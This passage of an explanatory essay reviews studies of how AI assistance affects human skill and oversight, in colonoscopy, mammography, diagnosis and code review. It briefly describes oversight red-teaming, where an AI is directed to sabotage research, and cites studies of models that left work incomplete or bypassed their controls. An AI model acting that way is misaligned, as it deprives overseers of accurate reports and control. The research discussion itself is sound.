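On days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. A hospital that compared only days with and without the software would credit the AI with a gain of about three points, although detection was about three points lower than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this kind of comparison may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a meta-analysis of 44 trials found detection rates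 of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. But Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, finds the suggestion hard to support without checking whether doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

### What else changed

The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors might find less, whatever software they use. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check whether anyone had hurried.

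The patients may have changed too. Those from the waiting list could have been at lower risk, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. In the whole sample, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so even a small change in the mix of patients could affect the rate. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

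The fall was also uneven. At one centre the rate went from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent, while at another it hardly moved, from 21.7 to 20.9. Siddique concludes that the best performers slipped the most. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three even if nothing changes. But it doesn't explain the overall fall well, unless the four centres combined happened to start with an unusually good period. The overall result depends heavily on the centre that started at 39.7 per cent. In the other three combined, the rate fell from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

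If the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The doctors' limited use of AI supports his view. The study's 734 AI-assisted examinations come to about 39 per doctor, or about 60 if the 400 introductory examinations are added, while each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations in their career.

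Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors looked at less of the screen when the software was on. Airline pilots' minds similarly wandered more with the autopilot engaged, but the Polish doctors would have had to carry the habit over to days when the AI was off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change *skill reallocation*, in which doctors with reliable software might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, including its blind spots. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the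 software is off or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether this reallocation happened, but the distinction affects the remedy, because doctors who have lost a skill need retraining, while those who have stopped looking hard may only need a reason to start again.

### Two studies that found no decline

By contrast, a larger study at a single centre in Japan found that detection did not decline in rooms without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors from 2021 to 2023, while half of the centre's examination rooms had detection software. They matched 2,356 patients from each kind of room on their characteristics and tracked doctors' performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far their results departed from expected results. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of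 at least 25 per cent learned faster, while those who had started lower showed no significant change in learning.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Ordinary gains from experience could have masked a real loss from using AI. The Japanese study also left out novices, so it provides no evidence about people who learn the job with the software from the start.

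*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, points out that in the study's supplementary data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, with more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious failure, and the detection rate would hide it, since a tiny adenoma counts as much as a dangerous one. But cancers are the growths doctors are least likely to overlook, so a twofold difference may be due more to which patients went to which room, despite the matching.

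Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers hoped doctors would learn from the software, and predicted that any improvement would last after it was removed. They measured the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, judging the size by eye.

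Among the seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, this percentage rose with the software and then partly fell back. Most of the remaining rise seems to reflect who did the examinations, because the three doctors with the lowest rates in the first phase did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the third. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds in the third phase were almost the same as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The percentage for the six experienced doctors hardly changed in any phase.

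| Study and doctors | When they worked without AI | Examinations with a finding, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | Before AI, then on days between AI days | 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, novices excluded | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
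| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and he and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI, and their detection did not decline. Detection may dip in the first few months in a way that a three-year trend hides, but no study has followed the same doctors closely enough to find out.

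The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five points. The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it may have missed the small adenomas that doctors are most likely to overlook. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on, as in a German randomized trial described in heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. They may have paid little attention to it, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it.

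Together, the three studies make a short-term fall in unaided detection plausible but give no good evidence of a lasting one. None reports a comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so the studies can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work periods with and without AI in random order.

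An American study shows that researchers can recruit large comparison groups. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, where 269 doctors at 42 facilities worked with AI software and 547 at 97 facilities worked without it. The AI raised adenoma detection at every skill level while it was in use. If some of the equipped facilities switched it off for a while, researchers could compare their doctors with colleagues who had never had it.

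### Radiologists and a mistaken AI

Finding adenomas without AI is also different from overseeing the AI. An overseer has to notice what the software misses while it is running, and none of the three colonoscopy studies used this as its measure of success. Experiments with mammograms have come closer, because researchers can choose cases where they know the AI is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, the researchers showed a suggested grade from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

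| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can be read as a test of oversight. A radiologist who graded correctly after a wrong suggestion had caught the error, and one who graded incorrectly after a correct suggestion had rejected a good answer. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 20 per cent of the correct ones, so their disagreement with the AI was little evidence that it had erred. The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46 per cent of the wrong suggestions and rejected 18 per cent of the correct ones.

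At these rates, in 1,000 cases with 50 AI errors (the numbers used for the Go example), a very experienced radiologist would catch about 23 errors and reject 168 correct answers, while an inexperienced one would catch 10 and reject 193. Expertise more than doubled the share of errors caught without adding false alarms, as the fourth step of the argument requires, but even the best group missed more than half of the errors.

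The counts are approximate because a radiologist might reject the AI's wrong grade but choose another wrong one. The experiment does not show how well the same radiologists would have graded those mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been hard cases that they would have misgraded anyway, in which case the table overstates the AI's influence.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of those cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

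This is strong evidence that people who know a domain well can still fail to catch an AI's errors. The readers knew enough to find most of the cancers the AI had missed, but they overlooked many of the same ones when they could see the AI's output. Their eyes also settled on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time. It is not clear that teaching them more about tumours would have helped.

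The readers did better on another set of cases, in which the AI had wrongly marked healthy tissue as suspicious. The median reader correctly cleared 21 per cent of these women when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Readers may have dismissed the false marks after seeing that the system gave them low scores, or having the AI may have made them less willing to recall anyone. The second explanation would lower both the number of cancers found and the number of false alarms, even if readers were no better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The study had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, too few to show which explanation is right.

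The obvious remedy is to have the radiologist record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This would keep the 71 per cent, and it fits the finding of Berger and colleagues that combining independent judgements works better than giving advice. It would also bring back many of the false alarms and take up time that hospitals hope the AI will save.

They have good reason to want that saving. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Patients can therefore be better off with an AI that rarely makes mistakes, even if doctors rarely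 catch the ones it makes. This is a good reason to use the AI, but it is little evidence that anyone would notice if the AI got worse.

### Flawed advice from language models

A language model can generate arguments for its diagnosis, whereas detection software gives a mark or a grade. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. He says the evidence that relying on AI can harm a doctor's judgement comes from single or weakly designed studies, and he does not think it shows how large or lasting the harm is.

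Doctors also fail to use good advice. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors who copied its answers would have done better on these written cases, but they would not have been checking it. An overseer has to tell good advice from bad, and telling people to trust the AI more, or less, only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

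Seeing the reasoning behind an AI model's advice does not always help doctors judge it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, published in 2025, tested this with difficult blood disorders. Doctors attempted a diagnosis a second time after receiving the model's answer, and a third time after reading its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect.

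This finding rests on an extremely imprecise estimate, an odds ratio of 46 for the second attempt with a confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that a doctor rightly ignored the model. The doctors tended to rate the biased responses poorly, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong without being able to work out the right diagnosis. Noticing may be enough for an overseer who can refer a doubtful case to someone else.

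*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised their odds of a right decision about tenfold, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy to well below its level without AI. According to the review, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

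This last result doesn't necessarily count against extraction, which also aims to give experts an account of what the system has learned. These explanations came with the answer they supported, at the moment of decision, and a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than the diagnosis alone. With extraction, experts would be taught beforehand and have time to practise and to learn where the system fails. Dratsch suggested something close to this in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), saying that teaching users about a system's reasoning process might reduce automation bias. His experiment did not include such teaching, so whether it works is still unknown.

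### Practising with the AI switched off

The more common proposal in medicine is for doctors to keep practising without AI, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and to audit doctors' performance with and without it separately. In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, propose regular AI-off sessions and structured tests of competence for trainees. They worry that doctors who wait for the software's marks will miss lesions it does not recognize. Siddique recommends practice with the AI off for experienced doctors too.

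Neither letter cites a trial of such sessions. The colonoscopy studies offer a rough, accidental test, because their doctors already spent much of their time working without AI. In Poland, 648 of the 1,382 examinations after the software arrived, about 47 per cent, were done with it switched off. Detection in those examinations still fell, and no one is likely to propose more practice without AI than that. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no software, detection did not fall. Alternating might have preserved the Japanese doctors' skill, but there is no way to know without a group that used AI all the time.

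Time without AI may not be enough, partly because colonoscopy gives doctors little feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually sees a normal bowel and moves on. Bainbridge argued that knowledge lasts through use and feedback. If so, unassisted sessions might do more good if the software ran silently in the background and showed the doctor afterwards what it would have marked. Practising on recordings in which the software had missed a growth would train the vigilance doctors need to oversee it.

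Recordings would also avoid a risk to patients. If the gap between AI days and AI-free days in Poland was real, switching the software off meant that doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients in every 100. That gap was small enough to be due to chance, and the software's benefit varies widely between studies. The American Gastroenterological Association has declined to recommend for or against its use because the evidence on cancer and deaths is too uncertain. If a hospital gains nothing from the software, switching it off would not harm patients, but the hospital would also have little reason to buy it.

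Separate audits also need large samples. An auditor would need about 820 AI-free examinations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A department could collect that many fairly quickly, but an individual doctor might take years, and the decline would go unnoticed in the meantime.

### Training with the AI and working alone

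Experienced doctors learned the skill before the software arrived. Researchers can only tell whether trainees acquire it while using the software by testing them afterwards without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, tested six doctors in Poland this way. Three had trained with the same detection software that the Polish centres used, three had trained conventionally, and all six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The team then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI.

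The doctors who had trained with AI found lesions more often than the others, which is the opposite of never-skilling. They found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of examinations, against 30.3 per cent, and sessile lesions, which lie flat and are harder to see, in 12.5 per cent against 7.1. In the examinations with a recorded time, they spent about a minute longer looking. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they had learned from the software's frequent alerts to examine the bowel more thoroughly.

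The result is less firm than the study's 6,000 patients suggest, because the relevant sample size is the number of trainees. Two groups of three may differ simply because some people are better at the job. In the first phase of the Norwegian trial, before any use of AI, the rates of the seven less experienced doctors ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. With that much variation, a difference of five points between two groups of three would often arise by chance. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to their groups.

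Pedersen and colleagues studied more trainees and found no lasting benefit, but their doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before first using the software. The software may teach more at the very beginning, when habits form. A trial could test this by randomly assigning a few dozen beginners to train with or without the software, then testing them all without it.

The detection software in all these colonoscopy studies marks lesions with a box on the screen, which shows the doctor where to look but not what makes the growth suspicious. Nobody in these studies extracted what the software had learned or used it to teach doctors. The studies can therefore show the problem of maintaining doctors' skill, but they don't test whether extracting the software's knowledge would solve it.

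Extraction might not help much in this task. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which doctors found more adenomas when a nurse, technician or trainee watched the screen with them. Most of those observers know less than the doctor. If the software helps for the same reason, its advantage is that it monitors the screen without lapses, which doctors cannot be taught to do. The case for extraction is stronger where a model has found a pattern that doctors do not know. To test it there, researchers would have to teach the pattern to some doctors and see whether they caught more of the model's errors than colleagues who had only used the model.

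People taught by an AI can learn a flawed skill that looks like a genuine one, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls *mis-skilling*. The paper describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students received misleading explanations from an AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than those made with no explanation, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. This resembles the inherited errors that might affect Go players, but it is not yet evidence that the students would repeat the mistakes later without the AI.

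Few trainees have had formal preparation for this risk. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5 per cent of medical trainees were already using AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1 per cent had no formal instruction in AI.

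## Software: engineers supervising code that models write

A coding assistant produces more code for engineers to check, so they can lose track of a system's work even if they haven't lost any skill. By contrast, detection software in a hospital doesn't create more patients, so a doctor who uses it has about as much to check as before.

### How much code models write

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. *Comprehension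 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for a similar share at Google, at least 75 per cent of new code.

Estimates of the share of code written by AI depend on who is counting and what they count. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70 and 90 per cent of the company's code, while Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said it wrote all of his. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed 90 per cent for many of the company's teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at the time nearer 50 per cent. AI companies sell coding tools, so they have an interest in high numbers. Fortune cites a study in Science that found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python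 functions that US programmers published on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Review at one company

Engineers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect and comment on before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

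By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to adopting AI and continuing to use it. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

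| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

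If these figures share a baseline, every 100 pull requests before the change became about 310 after it. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more substantive reviewing in total. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Greater expertise can't make up for the drop in careful reading. Let *c* be the share of faulty changes that somebody reads carefully and *d* the share of those faults that a careful reader finds. Review then catches *c* × *d* of the faults. Suppose *d* is 60 per cent, and take a written comment as the sign of careful reading. The share of faults caught would have fallen from 23 per cent (0.39 × 0.6) to 13 per cent (0.21 × 0.6). Even if careful readers found every fault, review would now catch only 21 per cent, which is still below the earlier 23 per cent. Extraction and teaching can raise *d*, but they don't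 give reviewers more time to read.

The calculation is too pessimistic if reviewers choose well, because *c* then rises for the changes that matter. Knowledge of the system could help here, since a reviewer who has learned where a model tends to go wrong knows which pull requests to open first. Some reviewers who approved changes without commenting may also have read them carefully. When people did engage with AI-written changes, they left about 9 per cent more comments than on other changes of similar size by the same author, which suggests they took them seriously.

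Other projects have similar gaps in coverage. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source repositories and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, though maintainers may have looked at them without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), also on open source, found that 79 per cent of the merged changes people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, which suggests that reviewers were not concentrating on the riskiest changes.

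At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Defenders of lighter review can cite these findings, which are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, developers can reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and the researchers had no data on defects or incidents.

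Automated review can catch bugs that human engineers miss. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had got past human engineers. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and when a model reviews code written by the same model, the writer and reviewer may share blind spots, like the AI and the expert who had trained with it in the Go example.

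Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too advanced for experts to understand. Figures from a study by He and colleagues support the point about volume. Most of the code in that study was ordinary commercial software, which its reviewers could presumably have followed, given time.

### Learning a library with an assistant

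Reviewers also have to acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn unfamiliar code when an assistant helps them write it. The 52 participants used Python at least weekly, and more than half had seven or more years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and code that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. The other half had the instructions and web search. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, what a piece of code does and finding errors.

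According to Anthropic, which hosted the research, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.74), and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

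The gap was widest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to an overseer's job. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative, but their explanation is plausible. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median participant with AI ran into only one. Several of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding how it works. Bainbridge expected knowledge to form this way, through use and feedback.

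By watching screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
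| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three patterns preserved learning, but participants who used them mostly only matched the 67 per cent that people scored without an assistant. The two who scored higher are too few to be strong evidence. Participants were also not assigned to patterns, so those who asked questions may be people who would have learned more anyway. The effort of retyping the assistant's code by hand did not seem to help, as participants who did so learned no more than those who pasted it.

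The experiment lasted about an hour and measured learning immediately afterwards. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work fast. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need even less from the user, but they did not test any. Engineers who are asked to practise unaided may not do so. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter instructions, about 25 per cent still did.

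### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with far more participants (1,222), though none of them wrote code. One group solved problems with a GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

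| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve three without knowing any fractions, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group and were excluded from the other. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand with an unaided test, and the effect shrank by more than half. That smaller effect is the safer estimate because the second experiment is the largest and best controlled of their comparisons on fractions.

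Participants who had used AI and then lost access to it also skipped more problems than those who had not used it. They skipped 20 per cent versus 11 per cent in the first experiment, 10 versus 7 in the second, which could be chance, and 8 versus 1 in the third. This matters for code review because a tired or impatient reviewer can always approve a change without comment. But the participants had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, nobody retested them a day later, and they may have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose it.

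The pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers also appeared in the second experiment. The 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. These participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

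### What Anthropic's engineers said

These experiments tested learners, whereas working engineers who already had the skill described a slower change. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in about 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 per cent of it. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results were easy to check.

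Some engineers worried that they were losing the deeper skills they needed to write code and to critique Claude's. One said that because output is so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior might propose. It took experience to see the problem, and if reviewers stop gaining that experience, they will miss the danger in such solutions.

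Others thought they were learning faster and could now work in areas they would once have avoided. Both accounts can be true of the same person. A back-end engineer who builds a user interface with Claude can do more kinds of work, but he is checking work in a field where he can't easily tell good from bad. Some engineers avoided this by using Claude only where they fully understood what it was doing.

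Trust also grew with use. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute. Another noticed that junior colleagues came to him with questions less often. Code review used to pass on knowledge as well as catch defects, so juniors may be losing two ways to learn from colleagues.

The survey predates much of the growth in Claude's share of the code. By mid-2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code. These accounts don't measure whether engineers catch fewer faults than they used to. People are poor judges of their own performance with AI, and Anthropic itself cites research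 in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. But the accounts come from people with strong professional reasons to think well of these tools.

### Asking the model to explain its code

The form of extraction that takes the least effort is to ask the model what its code does and why. The answers are easier to check than those from agentic interpretability, in which a model describes its own hidden workings, because anyone can read and run the code. If Claude's answer is that a function ignores empty records, an engineer can run the function on an empty record.

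In Shen and Tamkin's study, 21 of the 25 AI users with usable recordings asked for an explanation at least once. Users made 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. The five who combined generated code with explanations all belonged to the higher-scoring patterns of AI use. Explanations therefore look promising as a way to learn a library, but this is based on very little data.

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this would be enough. They argue that people build a skill by trying, failing and revising, and that no one learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. An explained program is also a finished product. Their argument is theoretical, and the results for the five programmers are a small piece of evidence against a strict version of it. A milder version fits the data better, since the seven people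 who asked only about concepts met many errors, fixed them without help and did about as well as the control group.

An engineer can also understand a program and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose an engineer asks for a script that deletes accounts nobody has used for 90 days, and the model writes one that deletes accounts with no login in that time and explains it accurately. The script will delete the accounts of customers whose software connects every day with a stored key and never logs in. Only someone who knows how customers use the product would notice this fault from the explanation, and that person might have spotted it in the code. A fluent explanation that repeats the misreading may make the change easier for a busy reviewer to approve, much as explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong diagnoses.

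Companies could find out which effect is stronger by planting faults in some pull requests, leaving others sound, and randomly giving reviewers the code alone, the code with an explanation, or the code with an explanation followed by a short quiz. Each group would get the same amount of time, and the company would compare how many faults each group caught and how many sound changes it rejected. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and others called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and tests whether its existing oversight detects the sabotage. They point out that the proposal emphasizes automated oversight, but a company could run the same exercise on its human reviewers.

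### Making people explain it instead

Bodkin and colleagues would instead have the engineers do the explaining. In their *comprehension audits*, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, and questions the people responsible for it. The format resembles a thesis defence, and nobody may use AI during the meeting. Between them, the contributors must thoroughly understand the design, what the implementation does and how they produced it, and have good familiarity with the findings. They have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does only as far as the field understands it.

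A failed audit stops work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the contribution. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release. As far as the authors know, no other published scheme for overseeing leading AI developers requires human understanding before work can continue. They also expect the audits to encourage more careful checking, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions were more likely to verify automated advice.

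This proposal is untested, but arithmetic gives it some support as a check on a company. If nobody understands a fraction *q* of the contributions and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Ten audits would expose the problem 89 per cent of the time if *q* is 20 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the time if *q* is 5 per cent. Auditors who choose well could do better. The company would still ship most contributions unaudited, so audits would protect individual changes only if the prospect of one made people study everything they merge.

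An engineer who must be able to defend every design decision will merge fewer changes, so the company loses some of the speed for which it adopted AI. Engineers might also cram from the model's own explanations the night before an audit. That could be a good way to learn, but an auditor who hears a correct account of what the code does would still not know whether the engineer could have noticed a fault in it.

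### The comparison with compilers

A natural objection is that engineers have always relied on layers they do not understand. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, which hardly anyone who writes a web application reads and most programmers never learned to write by hand. That is never-skilling on a large scale, and software got better because people spent the time on harder problems. On this view, source code is becoming another layer that specialists can look after, and an engineer's real job is to decide what the program should do.

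The comparison holds where people can state exactly what they want and test whether they got it. An engineer who asks for a faster version of a sorting function can run both versions on millions of lists and compare the results without reading the code. Anthropic's engineers were already delegating tasks that were easy to verify. The comparison also holds for throwaway scripts, where a fault does little harm.

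The comparison between a model and a compiler breaks down because they take different inputs. A programming language has defined rules, so a program means one thing, and a compiler that produces something else has a bug. A request in English permits many different programs, including one that deletes the wrong accounts. If the model writes that program, it hasn't malfunctioned in the way a buggy compiler has, and an engineer can find the problem only by examining what the model chose.

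Compilers are also shared by millions of people, so when one user hits a fault, the maintainers can fix it for everyone, and each part is understood by some specialist. An AI-written change to a company's billing system may have a single user, and if the engineer who merged it did not read it, there may be no specialist who understands it. Models can also take shortcuts, unlike ordinary compilers. Bodkin and colleagues cite studies of models that left work incomplete or bypassed the controls on them.

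Tests cover part of this gap, but if a model's code is based on a misreading of the request, its tests may be too. A formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it would come closest to restoring what makes compilers trustworthy. Someone would still have to understand the specification well enough to notice that "no login" is the wrong definition of an unused account.

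## Mathematics: correct proofs that few people understand

Some mathematicians already use formal specifications and machine-checked proofs, which software engineers mostly lack. In 2026, AI systems began producing major proofs that a computer can verify but hardly anyone can follow. Mathematicians can therefore know that a result is right without understanding why, whereas for the radiologists and the Go players the two went together.

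### How a proof assistant works

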